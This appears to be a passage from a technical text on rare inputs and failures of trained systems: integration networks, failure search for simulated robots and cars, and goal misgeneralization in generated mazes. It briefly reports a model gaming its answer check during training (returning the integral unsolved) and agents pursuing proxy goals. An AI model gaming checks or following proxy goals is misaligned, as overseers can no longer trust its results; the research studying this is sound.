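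Most exponents in this test are above 100 and therefore rare in training, so the 84.9% reflects both unusual numbers and unusual sums. The 29.2% for coefficient problems is better evidence about sums, since all of those coefficients are in the common range. Like other combinations, each of these sums is sampled much less often than its parts, because there are 10,000 ways to choose the two coefficients of one cosine but about 50 million sums of two such cosines.

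A parser would accept all of these sums, but the generator may be unable to produce some of them, because it has to build every large number out of small ones and each step uses one of its 15 operators. The sums of validation problems are less affected, because Welleck and colleagues used only short functions and kept the sums within the lengths seen in training. Even so, when they added four functions that the network had integrated correctly, the network failed to integrate the sum about four times in five.

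### Failures outside the support

Welleck and colleagues also raised the original generator's limit on the number of operators. The network's first answer was wrong on 1.6% of problems with up to 15 operators, 10.7% with 20, 17.2% with 25 and 59.2% with 35, so its performance declined gradually beyond the original limit. It failed less often on problems with 25 operators, which the original generator could not have produced, than on k₁ cos(k₂x) with coefficients up to 100. A check that strictly enforced the 15-operator limit would have rejected the 25-operator problems and accepted the cosine problems.

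In other problems, the correct answer needs a function that training never included. The integral of 169 sin(4x)/x is 169 Si(4x), where Si is the *sine integral*, a special function defined for this purpose. The network could not write Si, so it gave an expression made of a logarithm and a cosine instead. For −100xˣ, which has no integral in terms of the usual functions, it gave −50x², as if the input had been −100x.

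These inputs are short and use familiar operations, so a parser for the input notation accepts them. They are outside the support because each training pair had to have an answer in the permitted notation, much as the Karel filters removed programs that the grammar allowed. Training also contained no examples of declining to answer, because every function in it had an integral in that notation. A developer who wants the network to decline has to add that ability separately.

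### Confident wrong answers

On the exponential problems, k₁ exp(k₂x), the network's probabilities were no lower on average when it failed than when it succeeded. Welleck and colleagues tested this with 500 candidates per problem. When none was correct, the network gave its first answer an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.92 when at least one was correct.

The 0.94 is an average over only about 30 problems, because with 500 candidates the failure rate fell to roughly 3% of 1,000 problems. The other group is mixed, because it includes problems where the first answer was wrong and a later one was right. But a confidence threshold high enough to reject the complete failures would also reject a large share of the problems the network could solve, so confidence did not identify the inputs on which the network was unreliable.

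The network often gave the correct answer very little probability, so the answer was not simply hard to find among the possibilities. On average, the 500 candidates in the list accounted for more than 99.4% of the total probability, which left very little for any answer outside it. Correct answers inside the list often ranked near the bottom, where the average probability was about 0.0000035.

The network can still score excellently on fresh samples, because rare regions barely affect the score. Even if a developer calibrated it on fresh samples, so that answers with a stated probability of 0.94 were right 94% of the time overall, it could be wrong on every problem in a rare region.

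### Checking the answer instead of the input

Differentiation catches errors regardless of how often the generator produced similar inputs. SymPy differentiates the proposed answer, subtracts the original function and tries to simplify the difference to zero. If the difference simplifies to zero, the answer is right, even for an input the generator could never have produced. A membership check cannot confirm that any single answer is right.

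The developer can also have the network propose several candidates and keep the first one that passes. On the simple functions, this works well if the list is long enough. With 500 candidates, the failure rate on k₁ cos(k₂x) fell to 0.1%, from 28.2% for the first answer in the earlier test. On the 3,000 sums of two, three or four exponent problems, it was slow and did little good:

| Candidates per problem | Problems still unsolved | Time to check all 3,000 | Worst case |
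|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 89.1% | 28 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| 50 | 82.8% | 2 hours 15 minutes | 41.7 hours |

The worst case assumes that SymPy uses its full one-second limit on every candidate. The measured times are shorter because many checks finish early and checking stops at the first correct candidate. Going from one candidate to fifty raised the share of solved problems from about 5% to about 17% and took about 25 times as long. Checking only the first candidate took about a tenth of a second per problem. For inputs like these, checking one or a few candidates and then passing the problem to a computer algebra system or a larger model makes more sense than checking fifty.

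SymPy cannot always tell that two expressions are equal. It had so much trouble with hyperbolic functions that Welleck and colleagues left those problems out. They also counted most timeouts as successes, so the true failure rates may be somewhat higher. In a deployed system, a developer should treat a timeout as a failure. The system will then occasionally reject a right answer, which wastes time but does not mislead the user.

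This approach needs a task in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Shafiq and colleagues describe a task closely related to integration, computing a *Gröbner basis*, that does not meet this condition. A Gröbner basis is a more convenient set of polynomials that is equivalent to a given set, and researchers have trained transformers to compute one directly. A program can easily check whether the output is a Gröbner basis, but not whether it is the basis of the input polynomials, so a wrong answer can pass the first check.

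### Later systems

In some later work, the network's errors cannot produce a wrong integral. Shafiq and colleagues describe one model that chooses among Maple's 12 integration methods, aiming for the shortest answer, and another that chooses which rule SymPy should apply next when it integrates step by step. The algebra program does the integration itself, so a bad choice on a rare input only wastes time or gives a clumsy answer. The rule-choosing model cut the number of steps to about a sixth. Coverage still affects how useful such a model is, and the Maple model did less well on an independent set of problems.

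*Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) describes a generator that produces problems random differentiation seldom does. It writes an expression with unknown coefficients, then follows the Risch algorithm, the classical procedure for deciding whether an integral exists in terms of the usual functions, to find and fill in coefficients that make the expression integrable. Someone still has to choose the form of the initial expression.

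Language models can now solve much harder integrals than the 2019 network, and several groups have improved them by training on checked answers. In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a model wrote easier variants of difficult integrals and learned from the ones it solved. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition on which people typically score 15% to 30%. It scored 90% when it also trained on variants of each exam question before answering.

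During training, Simonds and Yoshiyama checked answers by comparing the proposed integral with a numerically computed area over five short intervals, allowing a 1% difference. Early versions of the check had loopholes. For example, the model learned to return the original integral unsolved, which is technically equal to the answer, until the researchers added filters. A developer who relies on output checks has to look for such loopholes, especially if the check is used to train the model.

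Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a generator to target its solver's weaknesses. One language model writes an integral together with its answer, SymPy checks the pair by exact differentiation, and a second model tries to solve the integral. The first model earns a reward only if the pair is valid, and the reward grows with the second model's failure rate. After three rounds, a solver with 4 billion parameters had improved from 52.5% to 74.6% on qualifying problems from Piotrowski and Yang's *AntiderivBench*, a benchmark drawn from the MIT competition, and from 28.8% to 51.0% on the harder competition problems. An earlier method without the check brought the same solver only to 30.5% on the competition problems after three rounds. Without the check, the first model can earn its reward with invalid problems that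 no solver could get right.

Recent language models have a weakness that resembles the 2019 network's trouble with sums, although the cause is different. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected problems that a model had solved in all three attempts and put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. Accuracy fell on six of their eight datasets, one of which consists of 1,000 integrals with random coefficients. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when the model received ten at a time.

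The models reasoned less about each problem when a prompt contained more problems, although they had plenty of room left. In a prompt of ten problems, each typically received a little under 30% of the reasoning it would have received alone. Problems that needed long reasoning were affected most. Li and colleagues found that each model tended to fail the same problems in prompts of different sizes, so a developer can measure which problems are fragile and send those in smaller groups.

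## Rare starting conditions for a simulated humanoid and a simulated car

A computer can check a proposed integral before anyone relies on it, but a developer can only test a robot's next step by running the controller and seeing whether the robot falls. The search for failures therefore has to happen in a simulator, before the robot goes to work, and the simulator's generator determines which failures the developer is likely to see.

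In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for failures of two simulated agents and tested only starting conditions from the test environment's distribution. A membership check for that distribution would therefore accept all of those conditions.

Both agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, which trains a network by trial and error to earn more reward. An *episode* is one attempt from one starting condition. In the first task, the network controls a humanoid's joints to keep it standing. The starting condition is a standing pose, and the episode fails if the humanoid falls. In the second task, the network drives a car in a racing simulator. The starting condition is the shape of the track, and the episode fails if the car hits a wall.

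### The cost of random testing

After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Suppose the developer then runs 300,000 test episodes, more than it used for training. The expected number of falls is 2.7, so the developer would see none, and conclude that the agent never falls, with probability e^(−2.7), or about 1 in 15.

The rule of thumb from the first section also gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% at n ≈ 3/p. Testing the humanoid therefore takes about 330,000 episodes. The car crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, so testing it takes about 3,000.

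One failure is too few to estimate the rate accurately, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root. An estimate within about 10% takes 100 failures, or 11 million episodes for this humanoid.

### Learning where an agent fails

Uesato and colleagues reduced the cost with a *failure predictor*, a second network that estimates from the starting condition alone how likely the agent is to fail. The final agent's own failures are too few to train it on, since 300,000 episodes would supply about three. But the agent had failed much more often earlier in its training, and the training process had already produced those episodes. The method uses them as follows:

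1. Collect the starting conditions and outcomes of episodes from training, when the agent was weaker.
2. Train the predictor to estimate the probability of failure from the starting condition.
3. Draw many new starting conditions from the test generator and score each one with the predictor, without running the simulator.
4. Run the final agent from the one with the highest score.
5. If the agent succeeds, draw a new batch and repeat.

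The median cost of finding a failure fell from 110,000 episodes to 33 for the humanoid and from 1,000 to 5 for the car.

The predictor saves time by scoring starting poses instead of simulating them. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this work, reports that scoring 3,000 candidates with ten predictors took about 30 seconds, while a single simulator run can take tens of seconds. However, the predictor does not make rare starts any more common. If falls depended only on the starting pose, and one pose in 110,000 led to a fall, the developer would still have to draw about 110,000 poses to expect one bad one.

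Picking the worst of many random draws is a simple search, and later researchers improved on it. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) alter starting conditions step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. Their search found 50% more failures than the original method across a parking task, a humanoid and a self-driving car. However, it can start from failures recorded during training and may return to them. In the parking task, replaying the recorded failures triggered 31 failures, while the search's two settings triggered 13 and 27. Xu and colleagues therefore count only failures that are not already in the training log.

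### Turning a biased search into a failure rate

A search that picks dangerous starts will find a failure rate far above the one users experience. *Importance weights* correct for this. Each test's weight is the probability of its starting condition under the ordinary generator divided by its probability under the search. This is the density ratio from the first section, with the search in place of the training distribution.

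Suppose one standing pose in a thousand is awkward. The agent falls in 1% of episodes that begin in an awkward pose and in one in a million of the others. Its overall failure rate is

0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 1.1 in 100,000. A random test of 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of finding nothing.

Now suppose a predictor recognizes the awkward poses. The developer keeps every awkward pose that the generator draws and one in 999 of the others, so half of the tests begin in an awkward pose. The weights are

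- 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 for a test from an awkward pose, and
- 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 for any other test.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the total number of tests. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 tests start from awkward poses, and about 50 of those end in a fall. The weights of those falls add up to 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 gives 1 in 100,000, close to the true rate.

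The reason this works in general takes one line. The search picks starting condition x with probability q(x), and a failure there contributes p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its ordinary probability. If f(x) is the chance of failure from x, the average contribution per test is

sum of q(x) × p(x)/q(x) × f(x) = sum of p(x) × f(x),

which is the true failure rate. The predictor does not appear in the result, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor. The only condition is that the search gives a probability above zero to every start that the ordinary generator can produce and from which the agent can fail.

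An unbiased estimate is right on average over many runs, but a single run can be far off. In the example, 99.5% of runs contain no fall from an ordinary pose, and their estimates centre on 1 in 100,000, which is slightly too low. About one run in 200 does contain such a fall, and the fall's weight of 1.998 pushes the estimate to roughly 19 times the true rate. A developer who makes one run will almost certainly get a good estimate here, but only because ordinary poses contribute little to the risk.

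A developer should also test starts outside the region where the predicted risk is highest. If outcomes are partly random, the error in the estimated failure rate is smallest when the search samples each start in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its chance of failure. If two starts are equally common and one is four times as likely to fail, the search should sample that one only twice as often.

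Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the failure rate this way, compared with 510,000 for random testing. On average, 510,000 random episodes contain fewer than five falls, so the precision they were aiming for was modest. The 34-fold reduction is far smaller than the reduction for finding a first failure, because estimating a rate requires knowing more than one place where the agent fails.

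Uneven weights reduce the information in a set of tests. This loss is commonly measured with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of tests when all weights are the same and shrinks as a few weights dominate. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, tested a real robot arm that places a banana on a plate. Their 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of 12.4. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7% for their improved system, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%.

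The problem gets worse if the search chooses a disturbance at every step of an episode, because the steps' weights are multiplied together. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts each choice to the system's current state. On four simulated systems, this method estimated failure rates more accurately than random testing and earlier weighting methods.

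### Rare starts or hard starts

The humanoid may fall from these poses because it seldom met them in training. If one pose in 110,000 leads to a fall, fewer than 300,000 training episodes would include fewer than three such poses on average. But these numbers don't establish the cause. By the region inequality from the first section, if an agent rarely fails, the starts from which it always fails must be rare, whatever causes the failures.

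The humanoid might fail from these poses because they are hard, as nested loops were in Karel, rather than because they are rare. Uesato and colleagues took the poses from episodes in which another agent had not fallen, so it was possible to stay upright from each of them. A pose could still be much closer to a fall than most. Separating the two explanations would require training the humanoid again with these poses sampled more often, as Charton did with small numbers.

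The car is a less suitable example. It trained mostly on tracks with sharper bends than the test generator produces, and fewer than 20 of its training tracks could have come from that generator. Almost every test track was therefore new to the car, including the 999 in 1,000 on which it did not crash, so a lack of training on test tracks cannot explain why it crashed on some and not others. Training on the sharper tracks cut the failure rate about twentyfold, a result closer to that of the greatest common divisor networks, which did better on ordinary inputs after training on others.

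He and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, which failed about once in 2,800 runs on ground with bumps and hollows. They trained a failure predictor on the current controller's runs, used it to choose risky terrain for further training, and repeated the cycle six times. The finished system uses the retrained controller where the predicted risk is high and the original one elsewhere. It failed 2.43 times per 10,000 runs, compared with 3.58 for the original controller alone, and 1.47 times after the researchers lowered the risk level at which it switches. Further training on randomly chosen terrain barely helped, reaching 3.57 at best.

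So the robot was capable of handling at least some of the rare cases in which it had failed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of terrain, because the two versions also differed in learning settings and amount of data. He and colleagues ran a better-matched comparison on two tasks in which random forces disturb a simulated robot arm. After 12 rounds with the same learning settings, the failure rate fell from 5.84% to 2.34% with guided data and to 3.36% with random data. Failures in this task were common to begin with, so this result is weaker evidence about rare starts.

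### Failures that earlier versions did not have

The predictor learns from how earlier versions of the agent performed. If the final agent falls when started in poses that earlier versions handled well, the predictor assigns those poses a low chance of failure and the search skips them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient when the final agent's failures are nothing like those of earlier versions.

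New failures appear during training. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) quotes Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test site, on a "seesaw problem" in which training a vehicle to solve one problem brings out another. He and his colleagues compared the original and improved systems for their four-legged robot on matched runs that favoured risky terrain. The improved system succeeded in 681 cases where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded.

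Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether earlier failures predict later ones. They took starting conditions from the training logs of three agents and ran the final agent on them again. The shares in the table are approximate and come from their counts of changed outcomes.

| Task | Logged failures that failed again | Logged successes that now failed | Final agent's failures that the log had as successes |
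|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Self-driving car | 62% | 6% | 44% |

For the humanoid, a start that had led to a fall during training was about ten times as likely to lead to one again as a start that had not, so the training log is clearly informative. Yet more than half of the final agent's falls came from starts on which an earlier version had stayed up. Some of this is chance, because Xu and colleagues ran each start only once, and a start with an even chance of failure will give a different result on a second run half of the time, even with the same agent. A predictor may still predict some of these falls, because it can recognize a dangerous start from its resemblance to others that failed.

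The predictors still helped find failures. Xu and colleagues' version is trained on the full record of each episode. It predicts how a new episode would unfold and estimates whether it would end in failure. With 50 simulator runs, an ensemble of ten such predictors found an average of 21.5 new humanoid failures by ranking random candidates. An ensemble that predicts success or failure directly from the starting conditions, as in the 2018 method, found 14.3, and the methods without a predictor found at most 4. This humanoid falls in about 7% of episodes, thousands of times as often as Uesato and colleagues' humanoid, so it is unclear whether the logs of a much more reliable agent would be as informative.

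A developer can limit the damage from a bad predictor by reserving some tests for random draws. If half the tests come from the ordinary generator, no weight can exceed 2. Estimating the failure rate then takes at most about twice as many tests as it would with random testing, even if the predictor is useless. When collecting data with the four-legged robot, He and colleagues reserved only 1% of choices for random terrain, so the weight of a single choice could reach 100. A smaller random share leaves more tests for the dangerous starts but lets an unexpected failure shift the estimate more.

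If the final humanoid had a new weakness that showed up once in a million episodes, a few thousand tests in the random half would almost certainly miss it. A developer who suspects a particular kind of starting condition can test it directly, but neither the predictor nor the random draws will reveal one that nobody has thought of.

### Searching without earlier versions

Some systems have no weaker predecessors to learn from. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a commercial planner for self-driving trucks, which chooses paths with a hierarchy of rules and then optimizes those paths. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck did not collide in 2,000 random runs, which puts the collision rate below 0.15%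 with 95% confidence.

Because failures were scarce, Warner and colleagues used the smallest distance between the vehicles as a graded signal. University of Michigan Engineering says near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. One search trained a network by reinforcement learning to choose position errors that lead to a collision. The other used a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate samples resembling its training data. This second search generated sequences of errors, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrained the model on those and repeated the process.

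In 300 test runs each, the first search caused a collision in 94.6% and the second in 3.1%. But the first had converged on a single pattern of errors, and its error sequences were far less probable than the second's, which were about as probable as ordinary random noise. A membership check would accept both kinds because the errors come from a Gaussian distribution. Neither percentage estimates how often a real truck would crash, because the noise model describes the largest errors the truck's sensors should be allowed to make, not measured errors.

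Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions from the second search. In four of them, it would have had to brake harder than is physically possible. The other five were failures of the planner. If the planner had been a trained system, more practice with such situations might have prevented those five. Only better decisions earlier on could have prevented the other four, if anything could.

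## Mazes in which the goal is rarely out of its usual place

On rarely sampled inputs, an agent can move skilfully and still fail by taking an efficient route to the wrong place. This is less obvious than a simulated humanoid falling or a simulated car hitting a wall. Researchers have studied it mostly in generated mazes.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view and do about as well as people on average. By optimizing the layout of the walls, they found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents, some with very different architectures, failed on the same mazes. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) report that random sampling almost never produces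 a maze with a high failure rate, and that failure rates stayed high after many walls were removed. Difficulty alone therefore probably does not explain the failures, although removing walls may have created some mazes that the generator could not produce.

### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that, unlike the previous ones, do not get lost. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one that training rewarded. The agent follows a *proxy goal*, which called for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in almost all training levels. (A level is one generated maze or game map.) This can happen even when the reward is entirely correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists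 goal misgeneralization among the ways in which AI models can acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

The best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They then made the end wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall" or "get the coin". In a similar experiment, a mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

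A "goal" here is a description of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path was goal-directed by comparing how probable the path would be if the agent were heading for some particular cell with how probable it would be if the agent followed an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, they found a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and a 7% probability that the path of an agent that got stuck was.

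In the original maze experiment, the generator always put the cheese in the corner, so a maze with cheese anywhere else was outside the support, and a correct membership check would have rejected it. A looser check, which only required one mouse and one piece of cheese, would have accepted it, just as a parser accepts the one-action Karel programs that the sampler could never produce.

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents on generators that placed the coin randomly in some levels. Doing so in 2% of levels was enough to make the agents miss the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. The researchers did not try any share between zero and 2%.

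### From absent to rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explored much smaller shares. They built three games on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, with random walls:

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, a mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy is to go to the corner.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually lies on a dish that can be anywhere in the maze. The proxy is to go to the dish.
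- In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse earns a reward for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it pays to collect every key. A few have 10 keys and 3 chests, and there a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

A *distinguishing level* is one where an agent can follow the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the intended goal. In the corner game, these are nearly all the levels with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers varied the share of these levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. At any share above zero, the generator can put the cheese in any free cell, so a correct membership check accepts all such mazes, and moving from one nonzero share to another is a pure density shift.

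The standard training method is *domain randomization*, which draws fresh levels from the generator throughout training. The agents trained for 200 million steps in the two cheese games. The published settings imply 128 steps per level, so a run contained about 1.6 million levels. The table shows how many of those levels were distinguishing and where the agents went when tested only on distinguishing levels.

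| Share of distinguishing levels | Expected count in training | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16 | corner | dish |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | corner | dish |
| 1% | 16,000 | corner | cheese |
| 10% | 160,000 | cheese | cheese |

The entries simplify a gradual change, but the scale is clear. In Keys and Chests, where training lasted twice as long, the agents also needed a share of around 10%.

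These expected counts are far above those in most of the earlier cases. Even at 0.001%, a run is practically certain to include some distinguishing levels. At 1%, the mouse in the corner game encountered about 16,000 of them and still learned to go to the corner. A developer who checked only whether the training data contained examples with the cheese elsewhere would have found many.

With the cheese in its usual place, the agents earned high rewards at every share tested, so they had not simply failed to learn the game. On distinguishing levels, the agents that missed the cheese still reached the corner or the dish, and in Keys and Chests, agents carried more keys than they could use.

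### Why average reward barely penalizes the proxy

Suppose 0.1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the other 99.9%. If it never finds the cheese in the distinguishing levels, its average reward is 0.1% below the best possible.

That is a very small loss. In these games, a reward shrinks by 0.1% with every step the agent takes to reach it, so an agent that always goes to the cheese but takes one unnecessary step per maze also loses 0.1%. Training on average reward therefore favours removing that step as strongly as it favours making the agent look for the cheese. When the cheese is out of its usual place in 1% of mazes, an agent that ignores it loses as much reward as one that takes about ten unnecessary steps per maze, and domain randomization still did not correct this behaviour in the corner game.

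Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training finds an agent whose average reward is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, then one of the agents that meet this standard follows the proxy perfectly everywhere. When it is put to use, its average reward falls short of the best by more than

β × C,

where β is the share of distinguishing levels among those it now meets and C is the amount that a perfect follower of the proxy can lose in each of them. With ε = 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.9, an agent within 0.001 of the best score in training can be more than 0.9 below it in use. The reasoning is that of the region-error inequality, with lost reward in place of errors.

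The theorem guarantees only that such an agent exists. Whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier to learn, as the dish game shows. The agent received the maze as a stack of grids, each showing one kind of object. The researchers included six identical copies of the dish grid but only one of the cheese grid. With a single dish grid, even domain randomization often produced agents that went to the cheese when distinguishing levels were rare. With the extra copies, domain randomization was much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish at the same share of distinguishing levels.

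It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, some of them on two different targets in succession, then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. One score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that were not used to calculate the scores. Features of the first target still influenced agents after they had trained on a second, so data from the last stage of training would not have been enough to predict their behaviour.

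Longer training helped only somewhat. In the dish game at a share of 0.1%, agents trained with domain randomization gradually began to go to the cheese after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the methods described below did after 200 million. At 0.01%, 1.5 billion steps would include about 1,200 distinguishing levels, fewer than the agents at 0.1% had met when they were still going to the dish. The experiment therefore does not show whether the number of such levels or their share matters more.

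### Choosing levels by regret

A developer who knows the proxy can fix this simply by putting the cheese elsewhere in a tenth of the levels. It is harder to find levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal when the developer doesn't know the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *regret*, the difference between the highest reward that any agent could earn in a level and the reward that this agent earns:

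regret = best possible reward − agent's reward.

An agent that always takes the shortest path to the corner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere and the agent misses it, its regret is close to 1. A search for high-regret levels will therefore tend to pick levels with the cheese away from the corner, as long as the agent ignores the cheese. The search for humanoid failures also concentrated on bad cases, but here the agent trains directly on the levels the search finds.

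Selecting levels for low reward would not work, because walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agent gets zero reward in such a maze whatever it does, so the maze is useless for training. Its regret is also zero, so selecting for high regret would exclude it. When the researchers selected for low reward in the corner game, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most of the shares they tested, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even with the cheese in its usual place.

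One method that uses regret is *prioritized level replay*. The version in these experiments works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of new levels from the generator and let the agent play them, without training on them.
2. Estimate the agent's regret in each level.
3. Store the levels with the highest regret, up to a limit of 4,096, and drop the others.
4. Train the agent on levels from this store, and update their regret estimates.
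5. Repeat, with about two batches of new levels for every round of training.

With 256 levels per batch and a share of 0.1%, about one batch in four contains a distinguishing level. If the agent keeps ignoring the cheese and the estimates are accurate, 4,000 batches add about 1,000 distinguishing levels to the store. These levels then make up a quarter of the store, 250 times their share of the generator's output, and an agent that ignores the cheese in all of them loses roughly a quarter of the reward. At a share of 0.001%, a full run of about 12,000 batches would supply only about 31 distinguishing levels for replay.

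A second method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the stored levels. In the main experiments, an alteration could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but not move the cheese. One level with the cheese in an unusual place could therefore lead to many others with the cheese in that same place.

### What the theory guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for low regret can rule out goal misgeneralization. If training finds an agent whose worst-case regret over a set of levels is within ε of the lowest any agent could achieve, then that agent's average reward on any mixture of those levels is within ε of the best possible.

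Because the agent sees the whole level, a single agent could act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels. This bound does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original generator, whereas bounds based on density ratios get worse as a region becomes rarer.

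The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The search must find the levels with the highest regret. If it falls short by some amount, the bound gets worse in proportion.
- Training must be able to use any level that users may send. The developer does not need to know which ones are distinguishing.
- The reward must be correct in distinguishing levels. The researchers point out that a reward function written with ordinary cases in mind may be wrong in exactly these.
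- The agent must see everything relevant about the level.

When the last assumption fails, some regret can be unavoidable. Suppose two mazes look identical to the agent, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent can open only one door. Its average regret over the two is at least one half. Once its regret in every other maze is below that, improving further in those mazes doesn't reduce its worst-case regret, so training to minimize the worst case can stagnate. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and proposes a refinement of the objective.

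### Results of regret-based training

The researchers combined each of the two methods with two ways of measuring regret. One measure estimates the best possible reward in a level as the highest reward that any version of the agent has earned there. The other calculates the best possible reward exactly, which in the cheese games only requires finding the shortest path. The exact calculation represents better estimators than developers usually have.

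In the corner game, all four combinations trained agents to reach the cheese at a share of 1%, where domain randomization failed, and some still worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust, working in all three games at every share above zero, including 0.001%. Replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest, because it can neither make more distinguishing levels nor measure regret exactly. Regret-based training took 80 minutes per run in the cheese games, twice as long as domain randomization.

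When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, replay had none to store, and ACCEL's alterations could not create any. When the researchers let the alterations move the cheese freely, ACCEL succeeded even though the original generator always put the cheese in the corner. This version trained on levels outside the original generator's support, so a membership check for that generator would have rejected many levels the agent could now handle.

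Another experiment restricted the cheese in distinguishing levels to a small square around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere. Domain randomization failed for every size of square, while the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded, producing agents that had learned to follow the cheese to places where it had never been in training.

For one agent from each training set-up in the corner game, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and tried 122 positions of the cheese. Agents trained with more advanced methods or higher shares generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents with good average results still missed it in isolated spots. A developer who tested only a few unusual positions could easily overlook these spots.

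### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Unlike in the other games, it did not increase the share of distinguishing levels, probably because an agent seldom opens all the chests quickly by chance when there are only three. If no version of the agent has done well in a level, the highest recorded reward is low, and so is the estimated regret. The estimate then misses levels that training should include. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the bad estimates harmed ACCEL more than simple replay because ACCEL could make more use of them.

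Exact regret avoided the problem, but calculating it for each level meant evaluating 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. This is feasible in a small grid with known rules, but in most complex tasks nobody can compute the best possible reward.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report a similar weakness in the two most common estimators. They use mazes in which a locked door occasionally blocks the only path, so the agent has to fetch a key first. Mazes with a blocked path are a very small part of the generator's output and potentially the hardest to learn. One of the estimators gives a level a high score only if the agent has completed it well at least once, which is least likely on the hardest levels. Their replacement also uses the agent's predictions of future reward, comparing the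 best outcome predicted during an attempt with what the agent went on to achieve. The replacement improved training with every method they tried.

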